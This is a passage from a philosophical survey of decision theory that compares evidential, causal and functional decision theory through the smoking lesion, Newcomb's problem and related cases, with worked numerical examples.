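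Rabinowicz raises a difficulty that seems serious. Levi lets agents assign probabilities to their future choices, so on Monday the smoker may use the population figures to assign a 38 per cent probability to smoking on Friday. When she starts deliberating on Friday, she must drop that figure, although she remembers her evidence and has learned nothing against it. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the thesis could treat the mind as modular, so that she still has the probability as a believer but can't use it as an agent.

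### What this means for the gene

Denying that the smoker has a probability for smoking does not by itself make her choice independent of the gene. Her credences about the gene are related by

P(gene) = P(gene | smoke) × P(smoke) + P(gene | abstain) × P(abstain)

Suppose her credence that she has the gene is 30 per cent, rising to 63 per cent if she supposes that she smokes and falling to 10 per cent if she supposes that she doesn't. Her credence that she will smoke must then be about 38 per cent. If she has no such credence, she must give up at least one of the other three. She could make the two conditional credences equal, as Price would advise, because her credence that she has the gene would then be the same whatever the probability of smoking. Or she could keep them at 63 and 10 per cent and have no definite credence that she has the gene until she has chosen.

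Under EDT, she should still abstain, because its formula uses only conditional credences, which, as Rabinowicz points out, can exist without a probability for the act itself. CDT would lose one of its inputs, her unconditional credence about her genes, but smoking would still be better whatever that credence was. It seems odd that deliberating about a cigarette should deprive her of a well-founded estimate about her genes, and that is a reason to let her assign a probability to smoking.

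The causal decision theorist James Joyce lets agents assign probabilities to their own acts. He holds that an agent's beliefs about her own free acts "provide evidence for their own truth", so she need not match them to her earlier evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that his disagreement with Ramsey's followers is largely about how to use words such as "belief", "intention" and "prediction". In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Price (2018) traced what both sides get right to the "transparency" of some first-person states. Roughly, a person who asks herself whether she will smoke ordinarily answers by deciding whether to smoke.

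The freedom Joyce describes applies to the smoker's credence that she will smoke, because she can make that true by deciding to smoke. It doesn't apply to her credence that she has the gene, which no decision can make true. Suppose she leans towards smoking and becomes 90 per cent confident that she will. If her credence that she has the gene stays at 63 per cent given that she smokes and 10 per cent given that she doesn't, her overall credence that she has it rises to 58 per cent. If she already knows about her craving, as in the tickle defence, both conditional credences are 79 per cent, and her confidence that she will smoke doesn't change her credence that she has the gene. So whether her choice is independent of the gene depends on the conditional credences, whether or not she assigns a probability to the act.

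### Proper deliberation

Price makes the agent's choice independent by assuming the choice has its own causal history, which is awkward in an account of causation. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, tries to avoid that assumption. On her account, A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when deciding on an option is good evidence that it will happen, and the agent's evidence leaves open both which option she will decide on and whether she will get the outcome she seeks.

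In Fernandes's example, Tamsin usually takes her umbrella when she sees rain, so her taking it is usually a sign of rain. But she can't properly take it in order to make it rain. If she has seen the rain, her evidence has already settled whether it is raining, and if she hasn't looked outside, her decision has no connection with the weather. Her housemate Tod should likewise ignore her umbrella if he knows that she chose it without any evidence about the weather.

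Fernandes applies the same reasoning to Gina, who wonders whether to give up smoking so as not to have the gene. If the gene works through a desire that is part of Gina's evidence, the tickle defence applies. Fernandes counts a desire as evidence if it is accessible to Gina, even if she hasn't noticed it. If the desire is not part of her evidence, Fernandes sees no reason to expect a correlation between her decision and the gene.

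This last step works better for the rain than for the gene, because rain affects Tamsin's decision only if she finds out about it, whereas a gene can affect Gina's through a desire she doesn't know about. Fernandes also defends a weaker claim than EDT needs. She counts an act as a cause of an outcome only if the decision settles whether the outcome obtains, so a partial correlation with the gene doesn't threaten her account. Under EDT, however, a partial correlation can be reason enough for the smoker to abstain. Fernandes adds that a partial correlation would also disappear if Gina's evidence included her desire, but this is the tickle defence again.

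In her dissertation, *A Deliberative Account of Causation* (2016), Fernandes criticises Joyce and Ismael for explaining an agent's freedom by appeal to a right to form beliefs unconstrained by evidence. She argues that their accounts end up relying on an unexplained ability to believe at will.

### An onlooker with the same evidence

Suppose the smoker has told her doctor everything she knows about herself, and the doctor knows nothing else relevant. Neither can tell whether she has the craving. The doctor's credence that she has the gene is 63 per cent if she smokes and 10 per cent if she abstains. On the view that Price draws from Ramsey, her own credence should be 30 per cent in both cases.

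She then lights a cigarette, and both of them see it. If her credence stays at 30 per cent, she will think it a good deal to sell the doctor a ticket for 40 that pays 100 if she has the gene. But 63 per cent of the smokers in her position have the gene, so if they all sold such tickets, they would lose about 23 on average.

If she moves to 63 per cent instead, she accepts that her act was evidence. She could have worked this out before lighting the cigarette, and also that abstaining would have left her at 10 per cent. A defender of the agent's standpoint may say that she should not have let these figures influence her choice. That may be right, but CDT already says so and doesn't need to deny that the act is evidence.

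The doctor's 63 per cent is an estimate of how likely the smoker is to have the gene if she smokes, not a prediction that she will smoke. He can also predict whether she will smoke, and she can prove him wrong if he tells her his prediction. But her authority over her choice gives her no special knowledge of how likely she is to have the gene if she smokes.

Price's argument about Coco's reasons survives this test better than his appeal to the agent's standpoint, because an onlooker can share the evidence it uses. If the smoker would abstain only to avoid bad news, the population's 10 per cent may not apply to her. Once she tells the doctor this, he should stop using that figure too.

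## When the correlation survives: the causal and the evidential answer

Suppose everyone wants to smoke, wants even more to avoid cancer, and knows that smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. Smokers and abstainers then have the same beliefs and desires, so a woman cannot tell whether she has the lesion by examining her own. Neal describes a case like this, in which the lesion affects the rule people use to decide. People with the lesion tend to follow a rule like CDT and smoke, people without it tend to follow a rule like EDT and abstain, and both groups think they are being rational.

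Ahmed considers such a lesion absurd. A real one would also make people smoke who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the two rules recommend the same act. Neal avoids this objection by stipulating that everyone has always believed in the correlation. He admits that this story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one. In his version, a woman who hasn't yet settled how to decide has no evidence about whether she has the lesion until she acts. With the figures from the running example, her credence that she has it is 63 per cent if she smokes and 10 per cent if she abstains, and reflection won't make the two equal.

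### How little correlation it takes

Newcomb's problem shows how weak a correlation can be and still divide the two theories. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. EDT then gives these scores:

One box: R × 1,000,000

Both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

At 90 per cent accuracy, one box scores 900,000 and both boxes score 101,000. One box is ahead whenever

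R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. So EDT recommends taking one box even if the predictor is right only 50.05 per cent of the time, plus a hair. At exactly that level, taking one box instead of two raises the agent's credence in the million by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth the $1,000 she gives up. A smaller prize raises the threshold. If the opaque box might hold only $10,000, the predictor must be right more than 55 per cent of the time.

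Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one. In any case, EDT's scores at 60 per cent are 600,000 for taking one box and 401,000 for taking both, so a philosopher who takes one box only when the predictor is nearly infallible isn't following EDT.

CDT's scores don't contain R. If p is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking one box scores 1,000,000p and taking both scores 1,000,000p + 1,000.

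### Keeping the contents of the box fixed

A follower of CDT can accept the evidential calculation but reject its use as advice. Stalnaker made this point in his letter. Someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the opaque box is empty, and if she had taken only one, she should have bet that it was full. But she has no reason to wish she had chosen differently, since she "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

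The agent doesn't have to believe that her act is independent of the hidden factor, as long as she weighs the outcomes by her unconditional credences. In a passage that Neal quotes, Lewis called it "essential" to use these rather than her credences given the act.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had reached the same advice in 1978 by developing Stalnaker's proposal. They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in getting what the agent wants. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their formula for usefulness as

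U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(S)

Here A □→ S is Stalnaker's conditional, "if I were to do A, S would hold", and D(S) is how desirable S is. The participant's choice comes too late to affect the forecast, so her credence in the million is p whichever act she considers.

The dominance argument for taking both boxes then holds. Nozick illustrated it with a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend can't speak, but the participant knows the friend would want her to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty.

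Neal makes the same point about his smoker with a comparison. Suppose you noticed that people you consider rational get cancer more often than people you consider irrational, perhaps because some gene affects both reasoning and health. You still wouldn't try to avoid cancer by doing something you thought irrational.

### One forecast for everybody

Neal expects people to find this reasoning easier to accept about smoking than about the boxes. To link the two cases, he devised an impersonal Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. In one version, the participants are adults from Toronto. The predictor has tried the problem on a sample of them and knows which choice is more popular. Every participant's opaque box contains the million if most Torontonians would take one box, and is empty if most would take both. Participants know only that the proportion who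 would take one box is either 80 or 20 per cent.

A participant who finds the two proportions equally likely, and thinks of herself as a typical Torontonian, should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, her credence that most people would do the same is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, she should be 80 per cent confident that the opaque one is empty. Under EDT, the expected value is therefore 800,000 for taking one box and 201,000 for taking both.

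| | Most would take one box | Most would take both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If any participant finds a million, they all do. People who take one box expect to be rich and people who take both expect to be poor, yet those who take both always leave with $1,000 more. The forecast depends on what other people did, and a participant's choice may resemble theirs because of the climate, shared genes or a book that many of them bought. She could never list all the possible causes, but under CDT she doesn't need to, because taking both boxes is better whichever of them is at work.

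The example removes one source of one-boxing's appeal, the feeling that the predictor has insight into this particular participant. But Neal suspects that some people who would smoke in the lesion case would still take one box here, which he attributes to confusion about a very complicated set of causes. A committed follower of EDT would instead say that the participant's choice is good evidence about the majority and that she should use it.

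### Using all the evidence

The case for EDT begins with an agent who wants to know how well things will go if she takes one box. Only the possibilities in which she does are relevant to that. As Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain the idea behind EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, the probability of the million in those possibilities is its probability given that she takes one box.

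CDT instead uses the participant's unconditional credence that the million is there. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, that credence is 50 per cent, so CDT values taking one box at 500,000. But she also believes that 90 per cent of the people who take one box find a million, and Ahmed stresses that nobody who faces Newcomb's problem has evidence that sets her apart from the others who face it. She therefore needs a reason to discount her belief about one-boxers when she evaluates taking one box herself.

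The causal theorist takes both boxes because her act doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. Ahmed agrees that it doesn't, but denies that this settles the matter, since the dispute is over whether an agent should ignore evidence about things she can't affect. He responds in the same way to the philosopher John Pollock, who supposed that the predictor relies on a gene and that a test would tell the participant which variant she has. Pollock argued that she would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so she should take both without it. Ahmed answers that the test changes her problem, because her choice is evidence of what is in the opaque box only until she has the result. He says that assuming this change makes no practical difference would "beg the question against EDT" (evidential decision theory).

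This is a consistent reply to Pollock, and it works against Nozick's friend too. But it commits EDT to endorsing some strange purchases. Suppose Neal's smoker can take a genetic test before deciding. Without the test, EDT recommends abstaining, for a score of −9.4. With the test, she would smoke whatever the result, for an expected score of −8.5. She should therefore pay up to about 0.85 points for the test, even if taking it is not itself evidence about her genes. Neal finds this clearly irrational, because she could smoke now and keep the fee.

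In Newcomb's problem, EDT can recommend paying to avoid information. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the participant pays them $1. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, not paying is therefore worth about $101,000 and paying about $899,999.

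According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen (2024) shows that only CDT respects the value of information. A defender of EDT can accept this and still defend the $1 payment, since people who refuse to look end up with more money on average. The smoker's fee is harder to defend, because she will smoke whichever result she gets and pays only so that she can do it without treating smoking as bad news.

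### Coins and soft drinks

Some writers accept EDT's advice even where the hidden factor is as mechanical as a gene. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a blog post written at the Foundational Research Institute, introduces a case called the Coin Flip Creation. Omega, an imaginary being that never errs or lies, tells you that it made you. It tossed a coin that day. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you so that you would take one box in this problem, and put the million in the opaque box. If the coin landed tails, Omega made you so that you would take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty.

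The coin is an ordinary common cause of your choice and the contents of the box, and Omega hasn't modelled your reasoning here. Under CDT, taking one box scores 500,000 and taking both scores 501,000, while under EDT they score 1,000,000 and 1,000. The post recommends taking one box. It adds that the case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, so anyone who agrees should also abstain from smoking when no tickle is available. Its reply to the complaint that you have no real choice is that earlier physical events determine everyone's choices anyway.

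A commenter objected with a story about three gurus who each teach a different decision theory. Omega gives each guru one child from a heads toss and one from a tails toss. Whatever the guru teaches, one pupil takes one box and the other takes both. The EDT pupil from a tails toss tries to take one box but finds herself taking two. So the coin, not the theory, made the successful pupils rich. The post's author replied that Omega could have determined which theory each child would find convincing, so that every child would act as she had decided.

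That reply meets the objection but creates a new difficulty. If the coin affects a child's choice by determining which theory she accepts, then a child who knows that she accepts EDT already knows that the coin landed heads. Taking one box gives her no further good news, so under EDT she should take both, which Omega has made sure she won't do. The theories still conflict only if the child can't tell how Omega made her until she acts, and Neal's smoker is in the same position.

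Newcomb's Soda is a similar case without a predictor. A participant has drunk one of two sodas without knowing which. One inclines people to choose chocolate ice cream, and the other vanilla. Anyone who drank the first has already won $1,000,000, and anyone who chooses vanilla gets $1,000. She can't feel the soda's effect. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* recommends chocolate, because choosing it is evidence that she has won the million.

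The post defends this by arguing that the past and the future are equally settled, and that the past only seems more fixed because people know more about it. Under its definition, choosing an act "determines" whatever past is compatible with that act, so in that sense a person could choose her genes. Suppose a perfect predictor guaranteed that everyone who pressed button A had a gene for living to 100, and everyone who pressed button B had one for dying at about 40. According to the post, she should press A, and even pay to do so.

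A follower of CDT can agree that the past and the future are equally settled. But she denies that an act's compatibility with a good past is a reason to do it, and the new definition of "determines" doesn't give her such a reason.

The post limits its advice in a way that resembles Price's argument about the chocolate lover. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with the good gene press A without thinking, while the only people who press A for evidential reasons have the bad gene. Pressing A for those reasons would then show that a person has the bad gene, so under EDT she should not press it. For the same reason, the post withdraws its advice about the soda if earlier participants, unlike the present one, did not know that the sodas affected the choice of ice cream. Many real medical statistics come from people who lacked such knowledge. Even readers who accept EDT's conclusion in these stories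 should therefore be slow to apply it to a correlation they have read about in a study.

### Who ends up richer

Defenders of EDT often point out that people who take one box end up with more money. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of this argument from Ahmed and Price. They argue that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. With a 90 per cent accurate predictor, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

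Causal theorists have replied that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they can agree that, before the predictor makes its forecast, it would be rational to develop a disposition to take one box. But once the boxes are in place, a person with that disposition still gives up $1,000 by acting on it.

Isaacs and Levinstein also describe the reply that the averages compare the wrong people. Among those who walk into a room containing the million, the ones who take both boxes leave richer, and the same is true among those who walk into a room containing only the thousand. One-boxers have a higher average because more of them walk into a room containing the million.

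Neal says that the argument from average returns fails in his impersonal problem, since two-boxers are always richer than one-boxers in the same population. But the result depends on which participants are compared. Suppose the experiment is run in two towns, each with 100 participants. In the first, 80 people take one box and every opaque box is full. In the second, 20 people take one box and every opaque box is empty. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000, exactly the values EDT assigns to the two choices. Within each town, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. A participant who doesn't know which town she is in can use either comparison, and the averages don't determine which one she should act on.

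Weatherson raises a different problem, using a game in which followers of EDT do worse. Before a fair coin is tossed, a demon predicts, almost infallibly, whether the player would announce "Up" or "Down" after each result. The player then sees how the coin landed and makes the announcement. The demon, which hasn't seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are as follows.

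| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce Up. If the demon expects Down after tails, it guesses heads when it hears Up and tails when it hears Down, so a player who unexpectedly announces Up after tails fools it. If it expects Up both times, it guesses at random whatever it hears. The player's expected payoffs after tails are therefore these:

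| | Demon expected Up after tails | Demon expected Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the demon is almost certainly right about the player, EDT assigns 34 to Up and 44 to Down, and so recommends Down. But if her policy is to announce Down after tails, announcing Up after heads reveals how the coin landed. She then gets 40 after heads, with no chance of 400, and averages 42 over many games.

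Neither announcement is better in both columns, and causal theorists disagree about such cases. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends a version of CDT that recommends Up here, because the Up row has the higher total (74 against 66). A player who follows this version always announces Up, so the demon always guesses at random and she averages 127.

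Weatherson argues that defenders of EDT can't rely on average returns, because almost any theory beats its rivals in some problem, but he doesn't conclude that EDT is false. If the payoff of 400 in his game were less than 60, followers of EDT would have the higher average, even though that payoff matters only after heads, when both theories recommend the same announcement.

The philosopher Ian Wells had given an earlier example of this kind. Ahmed replied that followers of the two theories had different beliefs about their own later choices and so didn't face the same problem. Weatherson points out that his players have the same beliefs after tails, whichever theory they follow. He adds that differing beliefs would also rule out the comparison in Newcomb's problem, where a follower of EDT expects to find a million and a follower of CDT expects an empty box.

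A defender of EDT might compare only players who have seen tails. Those who announce Down average about 44 and those who announce Up about 34, so EDT's advice still has the better record at the moment of choice. But EDT's formula calculates this same quantity, the average return to an act among people with the same evidence. The argument therefore relies on EDT's own standard, and a follower of CDT has no new reason to accept that standard.

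### Paying for better news

Lewis and Stalnaker objected that EDT recommends managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein think the objection is right but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, partly because FDT also recommends taking one box, even though it doesn't value good news for its own sake. EDT also doesn't recommend every way of hiding from bad news. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* considers a patient who gives the hospital a false address so that her biopsy results can't reach her. Since she knows why no letter has come, its absence is no evidence about her health, and EDT gives her no reason to give a false address.

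Isaacs and Levinstein replace it with a case called Torture. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. First they keep him in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, and it is 90 per cent likely to be red after tails and 10 per cent likely after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, so he can't tell which round he is in, but he is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

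If John doesn't pay, he should be 90 per cent confident that the coin landed tails. If he pays, this may be the second round of a game in which he also paid in the first, and then the red light is no evidence about the coin. His credence in tails therefore falls to about 87 per cent. That figure comes from a version in which the lights also differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason when two experiences might be identical. If John cares enough about avoiding torture, EDT implies that he should pay.

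But paying doesn't protect anyone. Among prisoners who see a red light at least once, about 84 per cent face torture, whether or not they pay. The ones who pay merely see more red lights, so each light is weaker evidence of torture. Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his dollar.

This is a serious objection to EDT as it stands, since John spends money on evidence that he knows he has diluted, but it doesn't show that the smoker who abstains makes the same mistake. People who abstain in the running example get cancer less often than people who smoke, whereas prisoners who pay face torture as often as those who don't. A defender of EDT could try to amend the theory for agents who lose track of time while keeping its advice about smoking.

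### Which facts to hold fixed

Isaacs and Levinstein write the two theories so that they differ in a single term. Let K stand for the factors that an act doesn't influence, and C for the factors that it may. Then

EDT score of A = Σ P(K | A) Σ P(C | K & A) × U(K & C & A)

CDT score of A = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K & A) × U(K & C & A)

In each formula, the first sum runs over K and the second over C. Given K, the theories agree about everything that follows from the act. If smoking also damaged the lungs directly, both would count that damage the same way. They disagree only about whether the probabilities of the earlier facts should change from one act to the other.

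A follower of CDT compares taking one box with taking both by holding the contents of the opaque box fixed and letting the predictor's success vary. If the box is full, taking both would make the forecast wrong. A follower of EDT instead lets the contents vary and holds the predictor's reliability fixed. *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues that CDT therefore considers impossible combinations, such as taking both boxes and finding the million in the Coin Flip Creation. CDT's defenders can reply that weighing an option always means considering some things that won't happen.

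Ordinary language doesn't settle which facts to hold fixed. Gibbard and Harper need a reading of "if I were to take one box" that leaves the prediction unchanged. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a defence of one-boxing, points out that people often use such sentences differently. Someone who always insists on eight hours' sleep might say, "If I had got up at 6am, I would have gone to bed at 10pm." In the same way, a participant can say that if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it. The paper allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the reading they need, but they would still have to explain why an agent should be guided by it.

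Formal results don't settle this either. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proof by Bacon (2022) that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, which he takes to be the basic quantity that guides action. A follower of EDT can deny that this quantity is the basic one. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that every sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard, so they look for a case where EDT's standard seems foolish.

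## How a predictor differs from a gene

CDT and EDT each treat the smoking problem and Newcomb's problem alike. A follower of CDT smokes and takes both boxes, while a follower of EDT who has no tickle to rely on abstains and takes one box. Some people would rather smoke and take one box. Gibbard and Harper argued that no rational agent can consistently do both, because in each problem something beyond her influence has already settled whether she gets the large prize, and she decides only whether to add a small one.

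Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to justify both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Its defenders hold that the right choice depends on how the correlation between choice and outcome arises. An accurate predictor has to work out what the agent's reasoning will lead them to choose, whereas a gene can cause cancer regardless of how the agent reasons.

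### Choosing the output of a procedure

FDT grew out of Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), which extended causal graphs to cover uncertainty about correlated computations and represented the decision maker as one of those computations. That theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but agrees with CDT about cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the idea its present form in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

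Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that the two problems differ even for a follower of CDT. Before the forecast, she would sign a contract binding her to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would refuse a contract binding her not to smoke, because signing would not make cancer any less likely. Causal theorists already accept this, so Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that the difference matters once the boxes are in place.

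Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number. They say the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function, because both devices compute it. The calculators also both happen to be pink, but their colours have no such connection. If the owner of one had bought a green model instead, the other would still have been pink.

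They think of an agent's decision procedure as a function too. It takes her beliefs and goals as input and gives an act as output. A predictor with an accurate model of her is computing that function, or something close to it, just as the second calculator repeats the sum. When she considers taking both boxes, she should therefore suppose that her procedure has that output wherever anyone runs or models it. In the notation for interventions,

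CDT score of A = expected value given do(act = A)

FDT score of A = expected value given do(output of the procedure = A)

### The two graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent called Fiona, who follows FDT. Leaving out some detail, her graph for Newcomb's problem is

forecast ← output of her procedure → act

Changing the output changes both the act and the forecast. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, the output "one box" is worth $990,000 and "both boxes" is worth $11,000, so Fiona takes one box. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her decision changing while an accurate model of it stays the same, but she doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

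These are also EDT's figures, so the smoking lesion is needed to tell the theories apart. In the paper's version, the lesion makes people love smoking, and Fiona cannot tell whether she loves it. The lesion determines which of two procedures controls her act, one that counts smoking as a pleasure or one that counts it as slightly unpleasant. Her graph is roughly

cancer ← lesion → act ← outputs of the two procedures

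No arrow runs from either output to the lesion, so her credence p that she has the lesion is the same whichever output she supposes. If smoking is worth 1,000 to someone who loves it, smoking scores 1,000p more than abstaining. The 1,000 is multiplied by p because the smoking-loving procedure controls her act only if she has the lesion. In the running example, where smoking is worth 10 to everyone, FDT gives the same scores as CDT, −8.5 for smoking and −18.5 for abstaining.

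Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. They prefer a case that EDT gets wrong even when the agent has perfect self-knowledge. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. She knows this, and she has just received the letter.

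Given the letter, paying is a sure sign that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. Suppose that one house in 100 has termites. People who would pay receive the letter in the 99 cases where the house has none and lose $990 on average, yet they have termites as often as everyone else. So a predictor's involvement makes a hidden factor depend on the agent's reasoning only if the forecast affects that factor.

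FDT has a less welcome consequence when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the money there. If she sees the million, CDT and EDT both recommend taking everything. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if her decision procedure had produced "take both", she would probably be looking at an empty box. In the smoking case, a blood test would settle the smoker's uncertainty about the gene and end the disagreement over smoking. Looking into the box likewise settles the agent's uncertainty about the money, but if she follows FDT, she still treats the box's contents as depending on her decision.

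Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who would leave the $1,000 almost always find the million, while people who would take both almost always find nothing. They also describe a parallel case in which a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will rescue him only if she foresees that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe. They say many people judge this case differently and think he should pay, although by then he has already been rescued. A causal theorist can again accept this as a reason to be the kind of person who pays, or who leaves the $1,000, and still deny that it is rational to pay after the rescue or to leave the $1,000 once the million is in plain sight.

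### Predicting from group statistics

FDT's advice about the boxes assumes that the predictor models the agent's reasoning. Neal thinks a predictor could instead do well enough today by sorting participants into categories, such as people under a certain height who have never studied philosophy, and using figures on how people in each category tend to choose.

One of his examples has two categories. For 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

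| | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and two for everyone else, it correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. Neal wants the two rates to be equal, which the predictor can achieve by also forecasting one box for a random 14 per cent of the larger category. It then correctly predicts 77 per cent of each group, far more than the 50.05 per cent at which EDT and CDT begin to disagree.

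To get the figures, the predictor would have to deceive people, because they may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. It would have to persuade a sample of people that it was already accurate, then watch what they did. It would repeat this until the accuracy it claimed matched the accuracy it could achieve. Neal admits that nobody is likely to try this, but it is possible with present technology.

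Overall accuracy is not enough, however, to meet Neal's condition that nothing a participant knows should change her estimate of it, given either act. If C means that the forecast is correct, B is everything she knows, and R is the overall accuracy, the condition is

P(C | one box & B) = P(C | both boxes & B) = R

He uses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour taking one box, to show how this can fail. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time, has predicted what two game show contestants will choose. The first, a single working parent, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a graduate student in philosophy, which is the only thing Cassandra asked her about. She takes both boxes, to the approval of her friends, and finds the opaque one empty.

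Neal points out that the student could have worked out the forecast before she chose, although the story is meant to make her look foolish. She knows that most philosophy students take both boxes and that Cassandra had no other evidence, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty whatever she does. If she took one box, Cassandra would almost certainly be wrong about her, despite the 99 per cent success rate. Her field of study screens off her choice from the forecast, as a noticed craving does for the smoker, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

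Neal then changes the story so that the student has only just taken up philosophy, after a career in military intelligence, and has no idea what other philosophers do. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is evidence of what they would choose, and so of what Cassandra forecast. If she thinks her unusual career sets her apart, her choice may not be evidence of Cassandra's forecast, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students and still be hopeless at predicting former intelligence officers.

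This worry arises for every participant, because everyone knows things about herself that the predictor does not. Neal models it with a predictor that is 70 per cent accurate overall. In one version, a participant knows that she shares a private characteristic with only a fifth of the population, and she starts with no opinion about how any group chooses. She should be about 56 per cent confident that the forecast is right, whichever act she supposes she performs. Her confidence is below 70 per cent because most of the predictor's record comes from the other four-fifths of the population.

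Strictly speaking, that violates Neal's condition, but EDT would still advise her to take one box. Let R₁ be her credence that the forecast is right if she takes one box, and R₂ her credence that it is right if she takes both. With the usual prizes, EDT favours one box whenever

R₁ + R₂ > 1.001

For this participant the sum is about 1.12. For the student who knows how philosophers choose, it is exactly 1, because her credence that the box is empty doesn't depend on what she does. So a participant can doubt that the predictor's record fully applies to her and still face a conflict between the two theories. The conflict disappears only when, given what she knows, her choice is almost no evidence about whether the box is empty.

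### Whose statistics apply

The smoker has a version of the same problem. Her figures of 63 and 10 per cent come from a population, and she has to decide whether they apply to her. Eells distinguished type-A beliefs, which concern a randomly selected person, from type-B beliefs, which concern the particular person making the decision. Neal relates this distinction to his own condition. Only type-B beliefs should guide the smoker's choice, and to get them right she has to find the right reference class, the group of people whose statistics she applies to herself.

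Suppose the people in the survey had never heard of the gene and mostly smoked or abstained depending on whether they had a craving. A smoker who abstains only because abstaining is good news is then in the same position as Price's chocolate lover, who had no statistics for people like himself.

Suppose 1,000 people know about the gene, share the smoker's values, and follow EDT using the survey's figures, and that their cravings don't override their decisions. They reason in the same way from the same information, so they all abstain. Three hundred of them carry the gene, the same proportion as in the general population. A member of this group who abstains therefore has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the gene, and her abstaining is no longer evidence that she lacks it, which was her reason for abstaining.

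This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for calling the problem confused. If an agent lives among followers of EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion in that group. The survey figures must come from people who decide differently from her, and the story only works if she doesn't realise this.

Nobody in the group smokes, so it provides no data on how often smokers carry the gene. If someone in it smoked by accident, and such accidents had nothing to do with the gene, her chance of carrying it would also be 30 per cent. EDT would then permit smoking. If the whole group noticed this and began to smoke, 30 per cent of the smokers would carry the gene, so EDT would still permit smoking.

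The argument fails if the gene affects how people reason, as in Neal's version of the lesion. The statistics there already come from people who knew of the correlation when they chose. A woman who has not settled on a rule therefore cannot place herself in a narrower group, and her type-B beliefs should match the population's.

Suppose a group of people all reason in the same way about Newcomb's problem and all take one box. A predictor that uses categories will treat them like everyone else in their categories, so the philosophers among them will find empty boxes and the members of more promising categories will find the million. If they know this, they can learn nothing about the contents from their decisions. But a predictor that follows each person's reasoning will have filled every box, and it would probably have left a person's box empty if that reasoning had led her to take both. Choosing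 a narrower reference class can therefore remove the correlation with a gene, or with a forecast based on categories, while leaving the correlation with an accurate model of the individual. That gives a follower of EDT some reason to smoke and take one box without adopting FDT.

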